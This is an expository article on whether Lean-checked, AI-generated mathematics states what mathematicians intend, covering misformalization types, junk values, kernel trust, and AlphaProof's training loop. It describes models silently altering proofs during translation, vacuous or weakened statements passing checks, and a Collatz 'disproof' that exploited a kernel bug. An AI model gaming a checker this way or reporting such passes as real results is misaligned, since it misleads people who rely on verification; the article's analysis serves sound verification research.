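# Faithfulness of formal statements in AI-generated, machine-checked mathematics

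## What does a proof checker certify?

A proof assistant is a computer program in which users write mathematical definitions, statements and proofs as code in a formal language. The program checks that each proof obeys the rules of logic. Lean is the proof assistant that matters most for AI-generated mathematics. Leonardo de Moura wrote its first version at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for proving software correct, according to the Computational Complexity blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

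For years people wrote Lean code slowly, by hand. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, gives the example of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which the mathematician Peter Scholze proposed in December 2020 to check a difficult proof of his own. A large team finished it in July 2022. AI systems now write Lean code in bulk. Anthropic's 2026 Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, far more than any referee could read.

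If Lean accepts a proof, then the formal statement (the theorem as written in Lean's language) follows from Lean's axioms. Lean cannot check whether that statement means what the mathematician intended. *Validating a Lean Proof*, part of the official manual, The Lean Language Reference, distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and claims only that Lean can check the former.

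### Lean, its kernel and Mathlib

Hardly anyone writes a Lean proof in full logical detail. Instead, the author, human or machine, calls tactics, which are small programs that search for a step or fill in routine algebra. Lean uses their output to assemble a proof term, a long expression in a simple core language that records every inference. A small part of Lean called the kernel reads this term and accepts or rejects it. A buggy tactic does little harm, because the kernel rejects any invalid term it produces. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, explains that users don't have to trust tactics, however complex. They don't have to trust a language model either. If an AI system invents a lemma or gives a faulty argument for a hard step, its proof won't compile. This is much of Lean's appeal to AI laboratories.

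Lean's core language contains almost no mathematics. Prime numbers, real numbers and most other familiar objects come from Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that human experts review. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* list 107,386 definitions and 220,675 theorems from 588 contributors. A Lean theorem about primes is about whatever satisfies Mathlib's definition `Nat.Prime`, so anyone who relies on the theorem also relies on the definition. This is fairly safe with Mathlib, but much riskier with definitions that an AI system has just written and nobody has read.

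### Stating a theorem and proving it

Mathematicians use the word "theorem" loosely, for a claim and for the claim together with its proof. Lean keeps the two apart. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, shows how with a tiny example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog that also sets out tests for AI-written Lean code. He defines a statement, gives it the name `FermatsLastTheorem`, and writes as its content:

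`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

In words, the code states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ. The statement is false, although it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Fermat's claim concerns positive whole numbers, which nobody needs to spell out on paper. Adding the hypotheses a > 0 and b > 0 repairs the code. The hypothesis c > 0 isn't needed, since any solution would then have a positive c.

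Lean compiles the faulty version, but compiling a statement shows only that it is well formed, for example that it doesn't add a number to a theorem. The faulty version is false, so no proof of it will compile. Its negation is easy to prove formally, with the zeros as a counterexample.

This mistake is easy to notice, since anyone who tries to prove the statement gets stuck. A mistake that makes the statement too weak is harder to notice. Suppose the author had remembered to require positive numbers but had written n = 4 instead of n ≥ 3. Fermat proved that case in the seventeenth century, so a Lean proof would succeed, the kernel would accept it, and the theorem would still be named `FermatsLastTheorem`. The author chose that name, and the kernel does not check whether it fits the statement.

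### From the intended theorem to the formal proof

So there is a chain with four links:

intended theorem → informal statement → formal statement → formal proof

The intended theorem is what the mathematician who posed or claimed the result meant. The informal statement is the wording in the paper, textbook or problem list. The formal statement is the Lean version, and the formal proof is the code that establishes it. The kernel checks the formal proof against the formal statement. The intended theorem and the informal statement exist as thoughts and prose, which are not part of the kernel's input.

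Errors can enter before translation starts. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues collected 227 statements from four university textbooks for *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a study of how well AI systems translate mathematics into Lean. They flagged 18 of the statements as false as written or as missing context lost in extraction. If a statement is false, an accurate translation of it is false too, even though the textbook's author presumably intended a true one.

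The next step is to translate the prose into code, which is called statement autoformalization when a machine does it. The output normally ends in `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, because the proof is a separate job. Autoformalization changes what a successful check shows. In ordinary theorem proving, someone fixes the target in advance, so any proof the kernel accepts is a success, but a model that formalizes a statement writes the target itself. As Zhang and colleagues point out, it can omit a hypothesis, change the domain or weaken the conclusion, and still produce code that compiles.

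In proof autoformalization, a model is also given an informal proof and has to translate that argument into Lean. A Lean proof attached to a paper does not necessarily show that the paper's own reasoning is correct. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, tested this by altering informal proofs of school and competition problems. They changed a single number or symbol, or deleted the justification for one step, and asked seven models to translate the result. For example, where a proof reads "from 2x + 3 = 17 we get 2x = 14", they might change the 14 to 16. A faithful translation keeps the 16, so that Lean's check can expose the error. The models mostly failed to do this, and often restored the original content without comment. Such repairs are useful when the goal is to prove the theorem, but they make the translation unfaithful. A reader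 who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can accept a silently repaired proof, provided that the formal statement is the right one.

### What "faithful" means

A formal statement is faithful if it expresses the intended theorem, and a misformalization if it doesn't. This definition depends heavily on what "expresses" means, and people have tried to improve on it.

Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LeanReviewBench*, a collection of test cases from real Lean projects, spell out what faithfulness requires for human and AI reviewers. The formal version has to preserve the conditions under which the theorem applies, its substantive assumptions and its conclusion. Equivalent rewordings pass, but strictly weaker or strictly stronger statements fail. Rejecting both makes sense for judging a translation, but the difference matters when deciding whether to believe a result. Proving a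 weaker statement leaves the intended theorem unproved, while proving a stronger one establishes it with at most a short extra argument.

Mathematicians' reflex here is to reach for logical equivalence: call a formal statement faithful if it is provably equivalent to a correct one. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, build their definition this way. They start from the fact that one English sentence has many acceptable formalizations, so they imagine a probability distribution D over the versions that competent mathematicians would accept. A candidate F is then ε-faithful if

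Pr(F ↔ I is provable) ≥ 1 − ε, for a version I drawn from D.

The definition above sensibly allows for different encodings, but its use of logical equivalence is a problem because any two proved theorems are equivalent. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "5 is prime" and "√2 is irrational", both of which are proved in Mathlib. To show that the first implies the second, one can assume that 5 is prime, ignore the assumption, and cite Mathlib's proof about √2. The other direction works the same way. The definition therefore counts "5 is prime" as a perfectly faithful rendering of "√2 is irrational", with ε equal to zero.

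Testing whether two formal statements are provably equivalent becomes a weaker check of faithfulness as provers improve. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 1 + 1 = 2 and Fermat's Last Theorem. Before there was a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, proving the two equivalent would have been as hard as proving the theorem itself. Now it is trivial. An equivalence test can therefore distinguish some statements with different meanings while a problem is open, but not after an AI system solves it. The problem also occurs in practice. Li and colleagues asked a language model to prove equivalences between Lean statements that do not mean the same thing, and under two of four prompts it produced valid proofs of both directions for about two in five of the pairs.

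Definitional equality, which Lean tests by unfolding definitions and computing, is at the other extreme and is much too strict. It identifies 1 + 1 = 2 with 2 = 2 but treats x + y = z and y + x = z as different.

Both groups therefore propose something in between. Li and colleagues count two statements as the same if each can be turned into the other through permitted moves, such as logical rearrangement or rewriting with an equation from the library, with no step that simply proves the goal. Yu and colleagues match assumptions with assumptions and conclusions with conclusions. The two proposals appeared in the same month, and they give different results in quite simple cases. For example, "if P then Q" and its contrapositive, "if not Q then not P", count as the same statement under the first definition, because one is a logical rearrangement of the other. They count as different under the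 second, because the assumption and the conclusion have swapped roles. Both answers are defensible. Mathematicians have never had to settle how much a theorem can be reworded before it becomes a different theorem, and there may be no single right answer.

Even a perfect relation of this kind would only compare Lean code with Lean code. It needs a reference formalization that somebody already trusts, and a candidate that repeats a mistake in the reference would pass. An informal statement can also allow more than one reference. Yu and colleagues mention "f is a constant function", which one could formalize as "all values of f agree" or as "there is a value that f always takes". The function from the empty set to itself satisfies only the first. The empty set usually doesn't matter, but sometimes, as with Fermat and zero, a neglected case decides whether the formal statement is true. Equivalence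 to a good reference is useful evidence, but somebody who understands the mathematics still has to judge what the author meant.

### What else needs trust

Even if the formal statement is faithful, a reader who accepts the theorem because Lean checked it still relies on the axioms, the kernel, and the proof having no gaps.

The axioms are the easiest to inspect. Lean's command `#print axioms` lists every axiom behind a theorem, and a normal proof uses at most three. `propext` makes two propositions equal when each implies the other, `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal in a quotient, and `Classical.choice` picks an element from any nonempty type. Trusting Lean's logic amounts to trusting a slightly extended form of standard set theory, which worries few mathematicians. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, recall the known result that Lean's logic is consistent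 exactly if ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is consistent together with infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", which are infinities so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. They add that the two systems prove the same theorems in second-order arithmetic, the language of whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

The same list also shows gaps in a proof. Lean turns each `sorry` into an axiom called `sorryAx`, and if an author assumes a hard lemma as a new axiom, the list includes it by name. The command is worth running because Lean's editor shows blue double check marks beside a finished theorem even when an earlier lemma it relies on ends in `sorry`.

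The kernel is a program and can have bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a complete Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof exploited a missing check in the kernel, so it proved nothing about the conjecture. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, from which any statement follows, and reported the bug. The developers had a fix within an hour. De Moura describes the incident in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), dated August 1. He stresses that the bug was a programming error, that Lean's logic is sound, and that only code that bypasses Lean's ordinary front end could trigger the bug.

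A second checker had also passed the false proof. Cautious users of Lean export their proofs and run them through independently written kernels, expecting that two programs will not share a bug. The best known of these, nanoda, had an unrelated bug, already fixed by then, and the fake disproof exploited both that bug and the one in Lean's official kernel. Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, admits in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, but says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura, writing two days later, drew a different conclusion from the same facts, because fooling both programs took two separate bugs and the user was running a week-old copy of nanoda. The developers then looked for more faults with help from an OpenAI model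 specialized in cybersecurity. It found several in the official kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. This is evidence for independent checkers, but it comes from a deliberate bug hunt, and Paulson was asking about errors caught in use.

By October, Lean came with four additional kernels and a command that runs a proof through all of them (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of these, con-leche, has a formal proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided that the set theory behind the proof is consistent. Anthropic's Claude wrote both the kernel and its proof, supervised by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The argument is slightly circular because Lean's official kernel checked the proof, and a compiler bug could still make the result unreliable. A Rust translation of con-leche guards against compiler bugs. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis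 appeared in November, people used con-leche to check it (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Breitner also says that he has yet to see an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to.

The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones and recommends a tool called comparator for both. Someone first writes a trusted statement, which is a human-reviewed file containing the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. Comparator then confirms that the submitted proof establishes exactly this statement, down to every definition it uses, with only the permitted axioms, and that the chosen kernels accept it. The reference also lists what a user must still assume. Most of these assumptions concern engineering: comparator has to work, its sandbox has to hold, and no bug may affect every kernel at once. More kernels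 and better software can make those assumptions safer. The user must also assume that nobody made a mistake in writing the trusted statement, and adding kernels does not make that assumption safer.

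## How can a formal statement differ from the intended theorem?

Even careful reviewers let faulty statements through. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures project collects mathematical problems in Lean for people and AI systems to solve. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper about the project, counts 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open research conjectures. Almost half of the statements come from erdosproblems.com, Thomas Bloom's catalogue of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics read every contribution, but contributors have still had to fix 291 misformalizations, which the paper sorts by cause.

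### Six kinds of mistake

The classification has three levels, which depend on the state of the informal statement. At the translation level, the text was accurate and explicit, and whoever wrote the Lean code got it wrong. At the underspecified level, the text was accurate but left out details. At the source level, the text itself was not what its author meant. The paper divides these levels into six types:

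| Level | Type | What went wrong | Repaired cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | Lean parses the code differently from how its writer read it | 9 (3%) |
| Translation | Semantic | The writer overlooked how Lean represents an object or operation | 103 (35%) |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | The code has a wrong quantifier or connective, or lacks a hypothesis that the text contains | 140 (48%) |
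| Underspecified | Implicit convention | The text relies on a convention that specialists leave unstated | 23 (8%) |
| Source | Reporting | The statement changed as authors repeated it, usually through a typo | 15 (5%) |
| Source | Mathematical | The text contains a real mathematical error | 1 (under 1%) |

In 252 of the 291 cases (87%), the mistake was in the code, not the text. But these cases include only mistakes that somebody noticed. A Lean expert can spot a misplaced bracket without knowing the subject, while noticing that a convention is missing from the text often takes a specialist, so the true share of mistakes that begin in the text is probably higher than 13%.

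A syntactic mistake can be very small. Erdős Problem 1054 defines a whole number f(n) for each n and includes the question whether the limit superior of f(n)/n is infinite, which means that the ratio exceeds every bound for infinitely many n. The faulty Lean version and its correction differ only in where a bracket closes:

```
atTop.limsup (fun n ↦ (f n : EReal) / n = ⊤)    -- before
atTop.limsup (fun n ↦ (f n : EReal) / n) = ⊤    -- after
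```

The symbol `⊤` stands for infinity. In the first line, the bracket places it inside the function, so the code is no longer about the intended open problem but about whether f(n)/n equals infinity for infinitely many n. That is trivial to settle, because f(n) is finite and so the ratio never equals infinity.

A formal statement can miss a convention that the original problem leaves implicit. Problem 58 on the number theorist Ben Green's list of open problems concerns two sets A and B of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members. The question is whether some sum a + b, with a from A and b from B, must be composite. The first Lean version covered every N ≥ 1, which made it false because when N = 1 both sets can be {1}, and the only sum, 2, is prime. Green meant sufficiently large N, as number theorists usually do in such questions, and the corrected Lean version includes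 that condition.

Reporting errors are harder to find, since the code can match the text perfectly. Erdős Problem 918 concerns the chromatic number of infinite graphs, the smallest number of colors that gives neighboring vertices different colors. Erdős and András Hajnal wrote in 1968 that certain subgraphs should have chromatic number at most ℵ₀, the smallest infinite size. Erdős left out "at most" in a 1969 paper. Without those words, no graph can satisfy the condition, because a subgraph with no edges needs only one color. Commenters on Bloom's website noticed this. DeepMind's prover AlphaProof found that the problem also has a trivial solution if it is restricted to induced subgraphs, which keep all the edges between their vertices.

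The six types overlap a little. For example, the website's version of Problem 128 said "subgraph" where it should have said "induced subgraph". The project classifies this as an implicit convention, since the problem is trivial without "induced", but acknowledges that it could also be a reporting error, because Erdős's 1993 paper includes the word.

### Values for undefined expressions

Many semantic errors come from one design decision. In Lean a function has to return a value for every input of the right type. On paper 5 − 10 is not a natural number and 1/0 is undefined, but Lean needs some value for both, and the value is 0:

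```
example : (5 - 10 : ℕ) = 0 := rfl
example : (5 - 10 : ℤ) = -5 := rfl
example : (1 / 0 : ℝ) = 0 := by simp
```

The first two lines differ only in the type, ℕ for natural numbers and ℤ for integers. The *Natural numbers* page of Lean's official documentation uses the same pair to illustrate truncated subtraction, which gives 0 when the true result would be negative.

Lean users call such results junk values. They don't make the logic inconsistent. Wayne makes this point in *divide by zero* about 1/0 = 0, a convention that many theorem provers share. The law x/x = 1 still requires x ≠ 0, so nobody can use it to derive a contradiction. Junk values also save work. Buzzard gives (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c as the standard example in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2023). The identity holds in Lean even for c = 0, where both sides are 0, so users needn't keep proving that c is nonzero.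 In a January thread in the *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026), James Hanson objects that mathematicians speak of undefined quantities all the time, and that Lean's handling of 1/0 does not resemble ordinary practice.

The trouble starts when whoever writes a statement forgets the convention. Two small examples show the two ways in which it goes wrong:

```
∀ a b c : ℝ, a / b = c → a = b * c
∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0
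```

On paper, the first line is true and the second is false. In Lean, the first is false because 1/0 = 0 but 1 ≠ 0 · 0, and the second is true because x = 0 works. Since a junk value adds a case, forgetting about that case tends to make "for all" claims false and "there exists" claims easy to prove. The effect is reversed when the claim is a hypothesis, because a hypothesis that is harder to satisfy makes the theorem easier to prove.

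In *LEAN-GAP*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) formalized 430 exercises from a standard graduate textbook, Dummit and Foote's *Abstract Algebra*, and found the first kind of failure there. Part of one exercise is to show that, for an odd prime p and a positive integer n, (1 + p) raised to the power p^(n−2) does not leave remainder 1 when divided by pⁿ. For n = 1 the exponent is p⁻¹, which isn't a whole number, and a human reader silently skips the case. Lean computes 1 − 2 = 0, so the exponent becomes p⁰ = 1, and the claim becomes the false one that 1 + p does not leave remainder 1 when divided by p. The AI prover Aristotle reported the counterexample n = 1, p = 3. Lee and colleagues blame the textbook, not the translation, and repaired the statement by requiring n ≥ 2.

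The same symbols can also denote different operations depending on their types. For example, 1/2 · 2 is 0 in the natural numbers, where division rounds down, but 1 in the rational numbers. *Formal Conjectures* considers a question of the form `1 / 2 * 2 = sorry`, in which the solver has to replace `sorry` with the answer. Both the natural number 0 and the rational number 1 would pass, because Lean uses both sides of the equation to determine the type, so the solver's answer would change the question. To prevent this, the project declares the type of an answer in advance.

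That still doesn't force the answer to be informative. One exercise in Lee and colleagues' collection requires the order of each element of the integers modulo 12, which is the smallest positive number of copies of the element that add up to 0. A solver could define the answer for i as "the order of i" and prove the result in one step. The kernel would accept this, since the statement is true. The researchers wrote a separate script to check that submitted answers meet each problem's specifications.

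### Definitions that mean something else

A library definition can also mean something different from what its name suggests. Erdős Problem 274 concerns groups, which are sets with an operation such as addition or multiplication. It asks whether some group has an exact covering by two or more cosets (shifted copies of subgroups), all of different sizes. In an exact covering, each element lies in exactly one coset. The first Lean version used an existing definition called `Partition`, applied to subgroups. This definition has its expected meaning for sets, but for subgroups it requires only that the parts together generate the group, which is much weaker than covering it. In the integers modulo 6, for instance, the subgroups {0, 3} and {0, 2, 4} have different sizes and together generate the group, so they satisfy the formal condition. But neither contains 1, so they are not an exact covering.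 The corrected version defines an exact covering from scratch.

Lee and colleagues give a case in which a person, not a model, made the mistake. Inverting a product reverses the order of its factors, so (ab)⁻¹ = b⁻¹a⁻¹. The handwritten Lean version combined a list of inverses with `foldr`, which groups the multiplications from the right but keeps the factors in their original order. The resulting statement was (ab)⁻¹ = a⁻¹b⁻¹, which is false in many groups. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 identified the error and suggested reversing the list.

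New definitions carry the same risk, without years of use behind them. Contributors to Formal Conjectures defined polynomials with only odd coefficients like this:

```
∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)                -- before
∀ i ≤ f.natDegree, Odd (f.coeff i)      -- after
```

In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every natural number i, and the coefficients beyond the degree are 0. Since 0 is even, no polynomial satisfies the first line. A theorem with that line as a hypothesis is vacuous, meaning that it is true only because nothing satisfies its hypotheses.

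Vacuous statements are easy to recognize in a toy example:

`theorem free (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) : 1 + 1 = 3`

Lean accepts a proof of this because no natural number is less than 0 and anything follows from a contradiction. In real code, the contradiction may be inside a definition, as with the odd coefficients, or come from two hypotheses that each look reasonable on their own.

A faulty definition can also make a concept too narrow without excluding every example. Another definition in the project covers groups of polynomial growth, in which the number of elements reachable in n steps is at most C · nᵈ for some constants C and d. The first version also imposed this bound at n = 0. One element, the identity, is reachable in zero steps, but C · 0ᵈ is 0 for every positive d. The bound can hold there only if d = 0, because Lean sets 0⁰ = 1, so the definition admitted only groups in which the number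 of reachable elements never exceeds a constant. Every theorem about groups of polynomial growth would have covered far fewer groups than its name suggests. The corrected definition imposes the bound only from n = 1.

### The extreme value theorem, three ways

Mohammad and Sheikh use a standard result from calculus to show how small the visible difference between a deep theorem and an empty one can be. The extreme value theorem states that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. For sets of real numbers, "compact" means closed and bounded, like the interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints. A faithful version is:

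```
theorem evt_A {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

The last line means that some point x in K has a value at least as large as the value at every point y in K.

Version B is the same except that it lacks `hne`, the hypothesis that K is nonempty. The empty set is compact but contains no point x, so version B is false. A careful translator could easily write it, because the usual English sentence omits the hypothesis too. In the terms of *Formal Conjectures*, this is an implicit convention, not a copying slip.

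Version C keeps all the hypotheses and swaps the quantifiers in the last line:

`∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x`

Now x may depend on y, so one can choose x = y. The statement is true for every function on every set, whether or not the function is continuous or the set is compact. Someone skimming the code would still see compactness, continuity and the right inequality. A prover would at least fail on version B, but, as Mohammad and Sheikh point out, success on version C produces the same signal as success on version A.

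Research-level code has quantifier mistakes too, and some of them come from how Lean handles variables. Erdős Problem 944 asks whether graphs of a certain kind exist for every k ≥ 4 and r ≥ 1. The first Lean version declared the vertex set V earlier in the file, and the theorem was readable but had no quantifier for V. Lean therefore fixed V before k and r, so the same set had to work for every k and r. The corrected version puts V after "there exists", so its size can depend on k and r.

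AI systems also make cruder errors in formal statements. Lee and colleagues screen model outputs for theorems whose conclusion is just `True`, and for hypotheses of the form `(h : True)`, which stand in for conditions the model didn't translate.

### A false "Goldbach" theorem

The strong Goldbach conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built a Lean statement that looks like this conjecture and has an easy proof. It covers even numbers from 6 up and requires odd primes. One can write its content as follows:

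```
∀ n : ℕ, Even n → 6 ≤ n →
  ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p ≠ 2 ∧ q ≠ 2 ∧ p + q - n = 0
```

In ordinary algebra, p + q − n = 0 is the same as p + q = n. With truncated subtraction, the difference is 0 whenever p + q is at most n. The statement therefore means only that, for every even n from 6 up, two odd primes have a sum of at most n, and the pair (3, 3) always works. For n = 20, Lean evaluates 3 + 3 − 20 as 0, so the pair satisfies the equation even though its sum is 6.

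The proof contains no placeholder or extra axiom, and its primes are actual primes. Karazoupis submitted it to an online version of comparator, the tool that checks a proof against a trusted statement. All six kernel checks passed, as they should have, since the formal statement is true. A separate check of 999,998 even numbers, using ordinary integers, found that the pair (3, 3) gives the correct sum only for n = 6.

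Nobody familiar with Lean would be fooled by a single line like this, and Karazoupis does not claim that the behavior of subtraction is a new finding. The experiment is useful because its only error is one minus sign in the statement. Writing `p + q = n` or subtracting in the integers fixes it.

### What a proof or a disproof shows

An unfaithful statement can still be useful, depending on how the formal statement F relates to the intended theorem I and on whether the prover proved or disproved F. Here, F is stronger than I if F implies I by a short argument, and weaker if I implies F by a short argument. Any two proved theorems are logically equivalent, so the argument must be short and must not rely on settling I by other means.

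| Relation of F to I | A proof of F shows | A disproof of F shows |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent, by a short argument | I is true | I is false |
| Stronger | I is true | nothing about I |
| Weaker | nothing about I | I is false |
| Vacuous or trivially true | nothing about I | (no disproof exists) |
| Unrelated | nothing about I | nothing about I |

Version B of the extreme value theorem is stronger than the intended theorem because it also covers the empty set, so disproving it does not disprove the intended theorem. The misstated Goldbach conjecture is weaker than the real one, since two primes with sum n also have a sum of at most n, and proving it does not help prove the actual conjecture. However, disproving a weaker statement also disproves the intended theorem. For example, Fermat proved the case n = 4 of his general claim, but if positive whole numbers with a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ had existed,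 they would have disproved the general claim too. Version C of the extreme value theorem is so weak that it follows from every theorem, because it can be proved without any assumptions.

For a theorem already known to be true, the main danger is a formal statement that is too weak, like the n = 4 version of Fermat's Last Theorem. For an open yes-or-no question, a statement that is too strong is also dangerous, because a disproof counts as an answer. In Formal Conjectures, a system may settle such a question by proving the statement or its negation. When the Lean version of Green's problem included N = 1, a prover could have disproved it with the sets {1} and {1}, and a careless scorer would have recorded the answer "no" to a question about large N. For this reason, the project has people inspect every result on an open conjecture.

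*Formal Conjectures* reports an audit of 100 statements from its collection, none of them open conjectures. The audit found at least 14 unfaithful statements and sorted them by roughly these effects. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but remained valid problems at least as hard as the originals. Four were impossible to prove as written. Three weakened the intended claim, and at most two of those had a trivial shortcut. The error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how many false successes to expect. On this sample, a prover that solved everything provable would score 96%, with a handful of its successes in doubt. However, the sample is small, and half of it consists of textbook facts, test lemmas and other supporting statements, which are easier to get right than research problems. Error rates in other collections vary widely.

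A proof can also establish more than the statement it was written for, a possibility the table leaves out. An unintended extra hypothesis makes a theorem weaker, but a proof that never uses the hypothesis also proves the theorem without it. For Erdős Problem 124, Boris Alexeev gave Aristotle the Lean version from Formal Conjectures, which at the time contained an unintended hypothesis. Aristotle's proof did not use that hypothesis, so it would still work without it.

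A gap between F and I may also be small enough to fill. A Lean theorem that covered Fermat's Last Theorem only for exponents from 5 up would be weaker than intended, but adding the cases 3 and 4, which were proved centuries ago, would give the whole theorem. Similarly, a universal statement that wrongly excludes 0 or the empty set can be repaired if somebody proves the missing case. Finding out whether a repair is trivial takes a person who understands the theorem, or at least a further proof.

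### Erdős Problem 978

Sometimes a failed translation shows that the question needs revision. Erdős Problem 978 concerns a polynomial f of degree k that has integer coefficients and is irreducible, meaning it does not factor into simpler polynomials. A number is m-power-free if no m-th power greater than 1 divides it, so a cube-free number is not divisible by 8, 27, 64 and so on. The original question was whether f(n) is (k − 2)-power-free for infinitely many n.

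Erdős (1953), in *Arithmetical Properties of Polynomials*, had proved a similar result with k − 1 in place of k − 2, and he knew that it needed an exception. Consider

f(x) = x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) + 24.

The product of four consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of 24, so every value f(n) is a multiple of 24 and hence of 8. Since f has degree 4, the theorem would imply that it has infinitely many cube-free values, but it has none. Erdős showed that such an obstruction to (k − 1)-power-free values can arise only when the degree k is a power of 2, and only from powers of 2. He therefore assumed, for those degrees, that 2^(k−1) does not divide every value.

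Lowering the power from k − 1 to k − 2 makes the condition on the values stricter, and the obstruction then reaches other degrees. Take

g(x) = x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4) + 8.

This polynomial is irreducible and has degree 5, which is not a power of two. The product of five consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of 120, so every g(n) is a multiple of 8. Since k − 2 = 3, the question is whether g has infinitely many cube-free values, and again it has none, because 8 is a cube. Degree 3 fails for a more trivial reason, since k − 2 = 1. A number is 1-power-free only if no prime divides it, so f(n) would have to equal 1 or −1 infinitely often, which no cubic can do.

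*Formal Conjectures* reports that it took several attempts to formalize the question. An early version of Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 978*, the documentation page for the Lean file, assumes that the degree is greater than 2 and that no prime p has p^(k−1) dividing every value of f. The cubics and g satisfy these hypotheses. The later version requires a positive leading coefficient and a degree above 3 that is not a power of two. This excludes the cubics, but the condition on primes still has the exponent k − 1, which suited Erdős's 1953 theorem but makes the condition too weak here. For g the exponent is 4, and since g(0) = 8, no fourth power of a prime divides every value. So g satisfies all the hypotheses, and the later version is also false, although the file gives its answer as `True`.

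The refined question in *Formal Conjectures* now has the right exponent. It requires that k be greater than 3 and not a power of two, and that for every prime p there be some n for which p^(k−2) does not divide f(n). This excludes g, because 2³ divides all of its values. Before someone corrected the exponent, a prover could have used g to disprove the Lean statement without resolving the refined question.

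## Where do AI provers get their formal statements?

An AI prover needs a formal statement to work on, and its developers need millions of them to train it. People can carefully write only a few, so Google DeepMind used a language model to translate AlphaProof's training problems and human experts to translate the competition problems that tested it.

Those test problems came from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AlphaProof solved three of the six, and a separate geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of gold. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) announced the result that July, and *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta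 and colleagues, 2025) described the method. AI provers have since moved from school competitions to research, and some now write the formal statement of the theorem they claim to prove.

### Translating a million problems

AlphaProof's developers translated about 1 million problems from ordinary prose into about 80 million Lean statements. There were so many statements because the translator produced several versions of each problem, and the developers ran it again whenever it improved. Having more versions made it more likely that at least one was right. The translation took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), more than the 80,000 needed for the main training run.

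The translator was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with extra training. Experts first formalized about 2,500 problems by hand and wrote out their reasoning for about 50 of them. Gemini generated similar reasoning for the rest, which gave about 7,000 examples. Further training used problems that already had a human-written Lean version. AlphaProof, run with little compute, tried to prove the translator's version equivalent to the human's, and each success became a new training example, for about 70,000 in all.

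This equivalence test is unreliable when the prover can prove both statements outright, since any two proven statements are trivially equivalent. Using a weak prover helps because it can't solve a hard Olympiad problem while trying to prove an equivalence, but a wrong translation of an easy problem could still pass.

### The training loop

AlphaProof learned by reinforcement learning, which means that it made many attempts and trained on the successful ones. Each round went as follows:

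1. A scheduler, which the developers call the matchmaker, picks a formal statement and decides at random, with equal odds, whether AlphaProof should prove or disprove it.
2. AlphaProof's neural network suggests Lean tactics, and a search program explores where they lead. The search budget starts at 250 simulations and grows with each recent failure on the same statement, up to 16,000.
3. Lean checks the result. Verified proofs and disproofs become training data, and failed attempts don't.
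4. The network trains on a mixture of its own results (90%) and steps from human proofs in Mathlib (10%).
5. The matchmaker updates the statement's record, which determines how much priority it gets in later rounds.

The supplement to Hubert and colleagues gives the weights behind that last step:

| Record of the statement | Weight |
|---|---|
| New, tried fewer than 8 times, or sometimes solved and sometimes not | 1.0 |
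| Still undecided after 8 attempts | 0.1 |
| Proved 12 times in a row | 0.001 |
| Disproved | 0 |

AlphaProof spent most of its effort on statements at the edge of its ability. It almost never went back to statements it had mastered, and it never went back to ones it had disproved.

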